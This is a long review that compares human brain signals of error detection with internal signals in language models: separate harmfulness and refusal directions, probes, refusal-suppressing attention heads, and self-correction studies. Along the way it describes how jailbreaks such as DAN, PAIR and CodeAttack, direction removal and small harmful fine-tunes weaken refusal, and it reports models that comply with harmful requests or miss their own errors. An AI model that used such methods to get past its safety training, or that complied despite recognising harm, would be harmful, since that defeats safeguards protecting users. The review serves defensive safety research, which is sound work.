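Holroyd and Coles tested the role of expectation with a flanker task in which one target letter appeared on 80% of trials and the other on 20%. People made errors on nearly 70% of trials when the rare letter appeared among copies of the common one, but on fewer than 5% when the common letter appeared among copies of the rare one. If, for illustration, a correct response is worth 1 and an error 0, V starts at about 0.3 in the difficult case and an error gives δ = −0.3. In the easy case, V starts at about 0.95 and an error gives δ = −0.95. The ERN should therefore be larger after the unexpected errors in the easy case, which is what Holroyd and Coles found.

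Yeung and colleagues obtained the same ordering from a model that doesn't compute expectations. They made the units for the common letter and its response more sensitive, as practice might. After an error on a common target, the correct response had the more sensitive unit, so its activation recovered quickly and caused a lot of conflict. After an error on a rare target, the correct response recovered slowly and caused less conflict. Although the model underestimated the ERN in the most difficult condition, the experiment can't show which theory is right.

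Other findings distinguish the reward and response-conflict theories more clearly. People also show an ERN-like potential when they are told that they did badly, sometimes when they made no response. Of the two theories, only the reward theory predicts this. However, it does not explain why an N2 occurs on correct trials.

The two could also work together, with conflict revealing errors and the dopamine system learning from them. The 2002 theory allowed for this, because in its flanker simulation Holroyd and Coles gave the model a signal for whether each response was correct. A later model by Holroyd and co-authors (2005) detects errors itself, by recognising states of the system and its surroundings that have acquired negative value.

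### Cancelling the slip

The ERN could be part of the attempt to stop an error, rather than a sign that something has gone wrong, as all three accounts treat it. Hochman, Vaidya and Fellows (2014), in *Evidence for a Role for the Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, used a flanker task in which some responses needed one finger and others two. When the wrong response involved two fingers, the ERN was larger and people corrected fewer of their errors. Together, these results are hard to explain with the conflict account, which ties the ERN closely to the activation of the correct response. Hochman and colleagues concluded that the cingulate helps people disengage from the wrong action.

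Pfister, Foerster and colleagues (2025), in *Error-Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto-Cancellation of Action Slips*, measured how long people held down a response key. Thirty participants sorted letters with two keys under a deadline of 600 milliseconds. They held the key for an average of 120 milliseconds on errors and 142 on correct responses, as if they had begun to withdraw the wrong press. The errors with the shortest presses came with the largest and earliest ERN. It averaged −4.2 microvolts for errors with short presses and −1.2 for errors with long ones, and peaked at 52 and 75 milliseconds respectively.

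This comparison alone doesn't count against the conflict account. In a conflict model, a correct response that recovers quickly both raises conflict and suppresses the wrong response sooner, so short presses should accompany large ERNs. Pfister and colleagues got a more telling result by statistically separating brain activity tied to pressing the key from activity tied to releasing it. They found an ERN-like signal in both parts, but when they ran the same analysis on a version of Yeung and colleagues' conflict model, the signal appeared only in the part tied to the key press.

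Pfister and colleagues propose that the ERN has two components, one for detecting the slip, tied to the press, and one for cancelling it, tied to the release. The release component was small. Errors and correct responses differed by 1.5 microvolts in it and by 10.2 in the press component, although the method attributed any activity the two shared to the press. Cancellation seems to add to the earlier accounts rather than replace them. The release component may also be a consequence of cancelling the movement rather than the cause of the finger lifting.

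### Lesions and single neurons

If one mechanism produces both the N2 and the ERN, damage to it should weaken both. Swick and Turken (2002) tested this in a patient with damage to the anterior cingulate. The patient had a smaller ERN than healthy people and corrected fewer errors, but the brain response to conflict on correct trials was not reduced. This suggests that the brain can register conflict between responses without producing a normal error signal. However, this is only one patient, and the conflict theory could allow for neighbouring regions that handle conflict before and after the response, a possibility Yeung and colleagues raise themselves.

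Recordings from single neurons give a more direct test. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where seizures begin, and some of these patients agree to do tasks such as the Stroop task. *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates* (Fu, Sajad and colleagues, 2023) reviews such studies alongside recordings from macaques. In both species, some neurons in the medial frontal cortex change their firing about 100 milliseconds after a wrong response, before any feedback. In *Single-Neuron Correlates of Error Monitoring* (2019), this activity appeared first in the pre-supplementary motor area, just above the cingulate, and about 50 milliseconds later in the cingulate itself. These neurons' firing also rose and fell with the size of the ERN from trial to trial.

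Most of the error neurons did not respond to conflict on correct trials, and most of the neurons that responded to conflict before a response did not respond to errors. A single population that measured conflict would have responded in both cases. This is strong evidence against the idea that the ERN is just a conflict signal. It is weaker evidence against the idea that conflict provides information about errors, because a detector like the one Yeung and colleagues simulated would also not respond on most correct trials.

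The error neurons also pose a problem for the reward theory. Dopamine neurons conduct signals slowly, so their signals would take about 100 milliseconds to reach the medial frontal cortex, and the error neurons are already active by then. In one part of the macaque frontal cortex, the neurons that signal errors are also separate from those that signal gained or lost rewards, and only the error neurons predict the size of the ERN.

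Fu and colleagues favour a revised comparator model, in which the brain predicts which action fits the current goal and compares this prediction with an internal report of the action it has selected. The prediction comes from the rule of the task, so the brain doesn't have to wait for further processing of the stimulus. Patients with damage to parts of the thalamus that could carry the internal report lost the ERN, while a patient with no sensory feedback from the body had a largely normal one. Much of the proposed circuit is still untested.

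In an experiment on skilled typists, researchers secretly corrected some typing errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words that had been typed correctly. The typists' explicit judgements followed the text on the screen, so they took the blame for the inserted errors and the credit for the corrected ones. But they automatically slowed down only after errors they had made themselves.

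### Does speech use the same monitor?

Speech is the closest human counterpart to what a language model does, because speakers produce words in sequence and often interrupt themselves. Yeung and colleagues speculated that conflict between intended and actual speech could also reveal errors. According to *Cerebellar and Cortical Correlates of Internal and External Speech Error Monitoring*, a 2021 study, a model of word production with a conflict monitor successfully simulated how well people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, detect their own errors. The frontal regions that respond to errors in other tasks are also active when people make speech errors.

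*Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, a 2020 review, describes evidence from slips in which speakers swap sounds. Some of these slips are clear false starts, which speakers catch early. A speaker who should begin with "g" starts too hastily with "b", then stops quickly when the correct sound catches up and conflicts with it. Speakers catch blended, less distinct sounds later. They do so just as well when noise masks their own voice, so they can't be relying on hearing the mistake.

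None of this requires speech and key presses to share a monitor, an idea that Acheson and Hagoort (2014) tested in *Twisting Tongues to Test for Conflict-Monitoring in Speech Production*. They recorded brain activity while the same people read tongue twisters made of invented words and did a flanker task. Both tasks produced an ERN. If one general monitor were responsible, people with strong signals in one task should tend to have strong signals in the other, but there was little sign of this. Correlations between individuals are a fairly blunt test because noisy measurements weaken them, but the result fits better with several monitors that work in similar ways than with a single one. The study did not rule out that speakers use conflict within the speech system to find their errors.

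### What each account would require of a language model

A machine built on the conflict account would have to keep processing the request independently of its own answer. In the flanker task this happens automatically, because pressing the wrong key doesn't change the letters on the screen. A language model still has the request to process after a mistake, but the mistake also influences what it writes next. To reproduce something like the late recovery of the correct response, designers would need a judgement that the partial answer can't easily influence, perhaps from a separate model or from a probe on hidden states that change little as the answer grows.

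A comparator would need a stored representation of the intended action, such as refusing the request, that persists while the text takes another direction. This representation could not be a particular sentence, because there are many acceptable ways to refuse. The comparator would also detect only departures from the intended action. If that action was to comply with a harmful request, a compliant answer would match it and produce no error signal.

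The reward account requires a learned prediction of how good the finished answer will be, updated as the model writes. Reinforcement learning often trains such a predictor, called a *value function*, and a sudden fall in its estimate could serve as the error signal. But a bad outcome that is expected produces only a small fall, as with the difficult displays in the experiment by Holroyd and Coles. If the estimate for a harmful answer is low from the first word, it might never drop, so a safety monitor would have to track the level of the estimate as well as its changes. The monitor would also miss any harm that the reward function does not penalise.

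To cancel a response, a system would need a way to stop it on detecting an error. A person can cut a key press short because it takes time, but a token is complete as soon as the software picks it. A language model can therefore only abandon the rest of its answer or withdraw what it has written, as the Llama model with the reset marker does.

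## Whether models hold a safety judgement that their output contradicts

A conflict monitor for safety would need two readings from a language model, one of whether a request or an answer is harmful and one of whether the model is about to refuse. If one internal signal carried both, as early results suggested, the two readings could never disagree. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a *refusal direction* in the hidden states of many open chat models. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Because they had found it by comparing harmful with harmless requests, other researchers often assumed that it also represented harmfulness.

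### Separating harmfulness from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by comparing the model's hidden state at the last token of the user's request with its hidden state at the last template token. Template tokens are the few tokens that chat software adds after the request to mark the end of the user's turn. They chose these positions because models refused harmful requests less often without the template tokens, which suggested that refusal takes shape at those tokens, after the model has processed the whole request.

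Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so distinguishing harmfulness from refusal requires cases where the model makes a mistake. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted had hidden states close to those of other harmful requests. At the end of the template, their hidden states were closer to those of other accepted requests. Harmless requests that the model refused were close to other harmless requests at the first position and closer to other refused requests at the second.

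A direction is the difference between two averages:

v = mean(h | harmful requests) − mean(h | harmless requests)

Here h is the hidden state at the chosen token and layer. *Steering* adds a multiple of v to h while the model runs. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction, taken from the end of the request, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Yet steering along either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions represent different things.

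To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues told the model that a user wants to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm. The model could answer only "Certainly", which indicates harm, or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". When the user wanted to make a bomb instead, steering against the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

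The second half of this test is weaker than the first. A commenter on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a post about the work on the forum LessWrong, objected that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal. The refusal direction may just favour words such as "No" and "Sorry". The bomb example supports this, because steering along the refusal direction also produced "No" there, which literally means that making a bomb is harmless. Zhao and colleagues accepted in reply that the direction may work by eliciting refusal words. If so, the test can't show whether steering along it also changes the judgement of harm.

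Some *jailbreaks*, prompts written to bypass safety training, lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harmfulness signal. A monitor that compared the two signals would detect a conflict in both cases.

### What safety training changes

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, traced how the two signals arise inside the network, using 18 pairs of models from before and after post-training. Each layer of a language model has two parts that add to the hidden state. *Attention* brings in information from earlier tokens, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) then transforms the result. To measure how far each addition moved the model towards refusing, Weng and colleagues calculated

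R(h) = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

where z_r and z_c are the scores that the model would give to typical refusal words and typical compliance words if it had to choose the next token from hidden state h. If the refusal words together are three times as probable as the compliance words, R is log 3, or about 1.1.

Probes could detect harmfulness even in the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve this. But in all 18 pairs, post-training strengthened the MLPs' extra push towards refusal on harmful requests. The median share of this push from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. Weng and colleagues also altered attention in earlier layers, which shifted R at the output. Restoring the later MLPs to their original values removed much of that shift, so attention seems to gather information that the MLPs convert into refusal.

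These results help explain why safety training can be shallow. The model can represent harmfulness before safety training, which mostly links that representation to refusal.

### Signals during the answer

Self-correction also requires a judgement of the answer so far. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a judgement by averaging hidden states over the first 32 tokens of an answer. They defined a harmfulness direction as the difference between the averages for harmful and benign answers, and a refusal direction as the difference between the averages for refusals and harmful answers. They measured both in Llama-3.1-8B under three jailbreaks.

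Before the model began answering, each jailbreak had a different effect. DAN, which asks the model to play an unrestricted character, left the harmfulness signal high and lowered the refusal signal. PAIR, which rewords the request, did the opposite, and CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, lowered both. Once the model was answering, the DAN and PAIR answers resembled ordinary harmful ones, with a strong harmfulness signal. CodeAttack answers had weaker signals but still differed from benign ones.

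Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it did not recognise the request as harmful. However, harmful and benign answers usually also differ in subject, so an answer about explosives might score high just because of its subject. Harmless text on the same subjects, such as advice on storing chemicals safely, would be a better comparison.

Oddly, the refusal signal was high in the DAN and PAIR answers, although the model was complying. Chua and colleagues interpret this as a refusal signal that comes too late to change the answer. Alternatively, the direction may not measure a tendency to refuse. In either case, a monitor that flagged high harmfulness combined with low refusal at these tokens would miss the conflict. Comparing harmfulness with what the model is writing would work better.

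### The refusal cliff

Reasoning models let researchers follow such signals over a longer stretch of text. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to estimate the probability of refusal from the last layer's hidden state:

P(refusal | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the offset b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The 256 training examples were refusals of harmful requests from one dataset and normal answers to requests from another. The probe read each example at its final token. It was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples. Yin and colleagues then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

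In models with poor safety records, the refusal score rose, levelled off and then fell abruptly over the last few tokens before the answer. The plateau was about as high as in safer models of the same family. Models with good safety records, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. The drop was larger in deeper layers. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and forced an answer, the drop became smaller and the models refused more often.

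The last tokens before the answer are a fixed template that closes the reasoning, so any information specific to the request must reach them through attention. Each layer has many attention *heads*, which gather different information. Yin and colleagues applied the probe separately to each head's contribution at the point where the refusal score drops. They found a few heads, scattered through the deeper layers, that strongly lowered the score. When they silenced these heads, using a selection cut-off of 3%, the rate of harmful answers fell below 10%. With a cut-off of 10%, the refusal score more than doubled. But silencing heads can damage other abilities, and silencing many can make the generated text break down.

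As a more practical repair, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the examples with the largest drops. They measured each drop by subtracting the final score from the plateau, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 would count as 0.7. They then chose the top 700 examples from a safety dataset of about 40,000. That is 1.7% of the data, as the paper's abstract states; the introduction gives 1.3%, which does not match the results. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs).

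| Training | JailbreakBench, Llama-based model | JailbreakBench, Qwen-based model | WildJailbreak, Llama-based model | WildJailbreak, Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| 700 examples with the largest drops | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| All 40,000 examples | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The small selection gives most of the benefit and reduces accuracy on a general knowledge test slightly less. But the main comparison doesn't include a set of 700 randomly chosen examples, so it can't show how much the selection itself contributed.

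Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse that the heads then suppress. But in the probe's training data, every refusal followed a harmful request and every normal answer followed a harmless one, so the probe may have learned to detect harmfulness or dangerous subjects rather than an intention to refuse. It also learned only from final tokens, which makes its scores in the middle of the reasoning harder to trust.

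Two later findings favour this second interpretation. In six Qwen reasoning models, Weng and colleagues could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs pushed only weakly towards refusal until just before the answer. The push then jumped to a median of 16.8, compared with 13.9 when reasoning was switched off.

The other finding comes from *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), which studied one of the same DeepSeek models as Yin and colleagues. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected requests because the model sometimes refused them and sometimes answered, then had it continue from different points in its reasoning. The first sentence often determined the outcome. On an identity theft request, the model refused every time its reasoning began with "someone is asking me how to" do it, but almost always complied when it began with "I'm trying to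 figure out how someone might" do it. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually. But if an early sentence has already committed the model to complying, a refusal score that stays high for the rest of the reasoning does not reflect that decision.

The suppressing heads might therefore carry forward an earlier decision to comply, rather than override a decision to refuse. Silencing them would increase refusals in both cases. A monitor could use the plateau either way, if the plateau reflects harmfulness and not just the subject of the text.

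### Whether probes detect harm or wording

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes that detect harmful requests were at least 98% accurate on data like their training data. Their accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar sets of harmful requests, in some cases to almost zero. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data.

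Wang and colleagues then made harmful requests harmless without changing their form, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in "How to make a bomb". The probes correctly classified these requests as harmless only 8% to 37% of the time. After the researchers rephrased the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned to detect the phrasing typical of datasets of harmful requests.

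Better training data can reduce this problem. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used a set in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as killing a Python process (a running program) and killing a person. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best classifier that saw only the text. On a second set of requests, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. The probes therefore detected more than words, but they still responded partly to whether a request sounded harmful.

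Even the punctuation at the end of a request may affect its harm score. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measures a harm direction at the last token of the request, as Zhao and colleagues did. In 71 of 75 training runs, which token came last explained the scores. After a correction for this, models from the same training recipe still largely agreed on which requests scored high, with a mean correlation of 0.74 across 21 recipes. The direction therefore also carried other information.

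All three studies tested requests. A probe that monitors answers needs the same checks on partly written answers, including harmless ones about dangerous subjects.

### Whether models use what a probe can read

A probe that detects harm accurately does not show that the model uses the same information. *SafeDepth* (2026), which studies models that skip layers to save computation, reports an AUROC of 0.946 for harmfulness at layer 16. In one example, however, whether the model refused a request for a fake news report still depended on whether layer 21 ran. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual model in which the harm direction was nearly perpendicular to the change that accompanied refusal. When the harm direction was added in the middle of the network, the effect faded before the output.

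*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also provides evidence that producing harmful text and recognising it rely on different parts of a model. It reports that removing certain weights impaired the ability to give harmful answers but not the ability to refuse, while impairing refusal left the ability to give harmful answers intact. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. A model's output could therefore contradict its judgement, but the finding doesn't show that the judgement is active whenever the model writes something harmful.

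Steering is a stronger test than probing because it changes the signal, but it can push hidden states far outside their normal range. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses a more natural method, *interchange patching*, which copies part of the hidden state from a model's run on one request into its run on a matched request. If refusal changes, then refusal depends on the information in the copied part.

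In OLMo-3-7B, copying one harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect that a full swap had on refusal. Copying 16 directions that represent broader moral content reproduced 24% of the effect on refusal but 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgements, so the model had moral information that hardly affected its refusals. However, with only 42 pairs of requests, the confidence interval for the difference between refusal and judgement included zero. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests, which makes refusal hard to study in this model.

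The other models gave different results:

| Model | What refusal depends on | Evidence from Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Mainly harm | Copying moral content reproduces 24% of the effect, and harm alone 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Broad moral content | Copying moral content reproduces 85% of the effect, and harm alone 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More than harm, but how much more is unclear | Copying moral content reproduces 54% of the effect, and harm alone 38%, with only 19 pairs |
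| GPT-OSS-20B | Mainly harm | Correlation only: the refusal direction has a cosine of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with other moral content |

Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the test in which steering changes a model's answer when it is asked whether a request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter version of the test that compared the harmfulness direction with random directions of the same strength. The best-known causal evidence for a separate harmfulness signal is therefore less secure in Llama-3.1-8B.

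Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, found another difference between model families. They steered models along a harmfulness direction on 100 prompts that each had a harmless and a harmful meaning. Qwen2.5-7B took the harmful meaning in 96% of cases and Mistral-7B in 74%, and both then nearly always refused. Llama-3.1-8B took it in 42%, but usually responded with harmful content and a warning. Raising the harmfulness signal is therefore often enough to cause refusal in Qwen and Mistral, but in Llama it may only change how the model interprets the prompt.

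When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that condemned a harmless request, GPT-OSS-20B refused in all seven cases. The model complied in six of ten cases when the inserted reasoning excused a harmful request. The samples are small, but they suggest that text inserted as the model's own reasoning can reverse its decision to refuse or comply. This is a further problem for self-monitoring, because a monitor that relied on that decision would be least reliable once the model had begun to justify a harmful answer.

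There is therefore fairly good causal evidence that models use information about harm when they decide on a request, although how they use it differs between model families. The evidence that models recognize harm while they are answering is weaker, because Chua and colleagues base their case on reading the signal, not on changing it and observing the effect.

### Training the judgement to drive refusal

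If a model represents harm but fails to act on it, developers could strengthen the link instead of adding a monitor. Chua and colleagues designed HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, to do this. For each harmful training prompt, it adds a penalty:

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities between the hidden state and the two directions, and m is the level that both should reach. With m = 0.5, a harmful prompt with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 has a penalty of 0 + 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal. On harmless prompts, a positive value of either signal adds to the penalty. HARC applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer. It also trains the model on written refusals and penalises changes in the model's behaviour on harmless prompts.

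The formula trains both signals to be high on the same examples, and they are then expected to rise together on new ones. It does not make one signal depend on the other.

On Llama-3.1-8B, HARC reduced the average success rate of four jailbreaks from 43% to 9%, and on Qwen2.5-7B from 63% to 13%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced it to 16% and 26%. The difference was larger on a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. HARC models refused about 3% of these, compared with 24% and 34% after ordinary fine-tuning. The coupling may not explain all of the improvement, since ordinary fine-tuning had no penalty for changes on harmless prompts.

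Versions of HARC that used only the request or only the answer were about as robust as the full version, but they gave more unnecessary refusals. The results therefore don't show that stopping these attacks requires a signal during the answer. Overall success rates also don't show whether the model ever began a harmful answer and then stopped.

Coupling lowered CodeAttack's success rate only from 35% to 29% on Llama and from 42% to 34% on Qwen. Under this attack, the harmfulness signal and the push towards refusal are both weak before the answer begins, so training has little to strengthen, and a monitor that compared them would detect little conflict. Weng and colleagues also found jailbreaks in which both signals were weak, and a better link between judgement and refusal can't make up for the missing judgement in those cases.

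A separate monitor could be more useful when someone tampers with the model. Chua and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to break HARC. In the models that Zhao and colleagues studied, the harmfulness signal largely survived fine-tuning that removed refusal, so a monitor reading that signal could still have raised an alarm. HARC deliberately ties the harmfulness and refusal signals together, so an attack that breaks refusal might also weaken the harmfulness signal.

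## Whether models notice their own errors while writing

The most detailed experiments on how language models judge their own output use ordinary mistakes, such as wrong trivia answers and calculation errors, because anyone with the answer key can check them, while people can disagree about whether a passage is harmful. The experiments test whether a model's judgement of its text can conflict with the process that produced it, an ability a safety monitor would also need.

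### First-order and second-order confidence

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5, "Canberra" 0.4 and all other answers combined 0.1. Under *greedy decoding*, the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer is "Sydney". The model's confidence in this answer is *first-order* if it is just the probability used to select it. A model with only first-order confidence can be unsure about Sydney, but it can never judge Canberra to be the better answer, because the chosen answer has the highest probability by definition.

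*Second-order* confidence comes from a process that is partly independent of the choice. Once a model has answered "Sydney", such a process might give Canberra 0.7 and Sydney 0.2, and the model could then reject its answer. The idea comes from research on human decisions. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They compare writing an answer and evaluating it to recall and recognition. A person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. Similarly, a model has to retrieve a fact to write it, but it can evaluate a finished answer by looking back at the question and the answer together.

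In the conflict account of the error-related negativity (ERN), the activations that led to a wrong key press keep changing afterwards, so they can come to favour a different response. A language model's probabilities for a token it has already written don't change, so any disagreement with that token has to come from what the model computes at later tokens.

### Judging a finished answer

Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, 7,227 trivia questions. The experiment had three stages:

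1. Answer. The model gave a short answer without any reasoning and rated its confidence on a ten-point verbal scale.
2. Verify. In a new prompt, the model read the question and its own answer, and replied Y or N to whether the answer was correct.
3. Correct. The model read the question, its answer and its verdict, and said what it now believed the answer to be.

Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.67. It could tell the two apart fairly well, but it missed most of its errors because it rarely rejected an answer. About five in six of the answers it did reject were wrong.

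Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% between the first answer and the last. Because decoding was greedy, the gain can't come from a lucky second sample. However, the researchers forbade reasoning in the first answer, and the last answers often included it, so part of the gain may come from the added reasoning.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the verdict was second-order by looking at what predicted it. Among the wrong answers, the probabilities of the answer's tokens did not predict which answers the model would reject (AUROC 0.48), but the confidence the model had stated earlier did (0.74). This is hard to explain if the model has only the signal that chose the answer. Across all the questions, however, the token probabilities, a first-order measure of confidence, predicted correctness about as well as stated confidence did (0.76 against 0.74).

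The researchers then examined the newline after the answer in the second prompt. The hidden state at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the state at this newline reflects the question and answer but not the later request to verify. A probe on this state predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of behavioural measures, which included stated confidence and whether the answer was correct. For wrong answers alone, the probe reached 0.958 and the behavioural measures 0.715. Because the probe predicts the model's verdict rather than whether the answer is correct, a perfect probe would also endorse the 68% of errors that the model endorsed.

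Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. In both groups, about a third of the new answers were right, and neither stated confidence nor the strength of the verdict predicted which ones. The newline probe predicted this weakly, with an AUROC of 0.614 on 856 cases. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the hidden state encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix its mistake. The replications are stronger evidence for this. The same kind of probe reached an AUROC of 0.774 in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.862 when Gemma had to classify the logical relation between two sentences, although that task leaves only two other labels to choose from after a wrong answer.

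To test whether the model uses this signal, the researchers took 1,000 questions and replaced the answer's tokens in the verification prompt with averages over other answers. This lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original hidden state at one position at a time. Restoring the newline in a middle layer raised d′ to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. Probes could also predict the verdict from some later tokens, but restoring those had no effect. Erasing only the newline's state did not impair error detection, because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information. The newline's state therefore contains enough information for the model to detect an error. It may contain the answer itself as well as an evaluation of it, in which case later layers could still be doing part of the evaluation.

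### Confidence in the middle of a solution

To stop partway through an answer, a model must judge its work while it is still writing. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ*, Theron (2026) tested this ability in four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters as they solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, the model gave one percentage for its confidence in that step and another for its confidence that everything so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each solution. In a check on solutions with known errors, it found the exact step 85% of the time. Theron kept only problems that a model solved on some attempts and not on others, which left 2,017 solutions with an error.

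At the first wrong step, the models' average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. In three of the four models, confidence fell by ten points or more in fewer than 2% of cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell that much in 8.7% of cases, but also at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. Because later steps are more likely to come after an error, Theron compared steps only with others at the same position in a solution. The AUROC was then between 0.500 and 0.561, close to chance.

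The two percentages were also inconsistent with each other. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. For the chance that all the steps were right, the models mostly repeated their figure for the latest step.

In a second experiment, Theron cut solutions off after the first wrong step, wrote in 95% or 10% for both figures, and let the model continue. The lower figure raised the share of continuations that reached the right answer by 3.7 to 22.5 points. After a correct step, the same doubt did damage:

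| Model | After a wrong step: 95% stated | After a wrong step: 10% stated | After a correct step: 95% stated | After a correct step: 10% stated | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% | 56.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% | 67.3% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% | 44.6% |

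The last column gives the share of warnings that would have to follow real errors for the gains to match the losses:

break-even precision = loss / (gain + loss)

For Llama, the gain after wrong steps is 10.2 points and the loss after correct steps is 13.0, so the result is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%.

Theron also tried a prompt that told the models to re-examine their work whenever their confidence in the solution fell below 50%. With doubt inserted, Qwen and Phi-4 recovered from about 38% of wrong steps and Llama from 32.5%, but Llama's success after correct steps fell by 22.8 points. Its continuations showed signs of backtracking 92.3% of the time after a wrong step and 91.7% of the time after a correct one. When 95% confidence was inserted under the same prompt instead, the figures were 49.1% and at most 4.5%. Llama therefore did respond to actual errors, but the inserted doubt made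 it reconsider almost everything. These models can act on doubt, but they rarely state any when it would be useful.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The models were overconfident in both experiments, but they differed in how well they distinguished correct outputs from incorrect ones. Gemma's d′ of 1.67 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88, while Theron's models were near 0.5.

Part of this gap may come from the stated percentages. Phi-4's average was 99.9%, and when almost all the scores are tied, AUROC is close to 0.5 whatever the hidden states contain. The result shows that the stated percentages are nearly useless, but Theron did not examine hidden states or token probabilities, so a model could still hold information that its percentages don't reflect.

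Some evidence suggests that models hold information about whether their answers will be right while they are still writing them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. Among answers that had not stated a conclusion after 48 tokens, a probe on the hidden states predicted whether the conclusion would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. However, the probe did no better than the best predictor that used only the visible text, another language model fine-tuned for the task. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 before the model had written any code. Because no code existed yet, this signal can't come from detecting a particular mistake, though it could reflect how hard the task is for the model.

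Question difficulty may also account for some of Gemma's success. Trivia questions range from easy to obscure, and a model could doubt its answers to the obscure ones without evaluating the answers themselves. Theron's choice of problems removes much of this variation. Kumaran and colleagues estimated how reliably Gemma knew each answer by sampling 20 responses per question, and the newline probe still improved their predictions of which answers would change. But this doesn't show how much of the d′ would remain if all the questions were equally hard.

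A wrong step in a derivation may also be harder to notice than a wrong name, which may look out of place next to the question. The wrong step often looks like a correct one, and checking it may mean redoing the calculation.

The remaining factor is timing. Gemma judged a finished answer in a new prompt, whereas Theron's models rated each step partway through their own text. To isolate this factor, Theron proposes showing the models their unfinished solutions in a new prompt and having them rate the solutions there. Nobody has yet reported that test on these solutions, but two other studies ran similar tests.

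### The same error in the model's text and in the user's

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake in one of two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model's reply already contains the answer 3. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. One model ended its turn without comment in the first case and corrected the user in the second. Tsui measures the difference as a *blind spot*:

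blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's turn)

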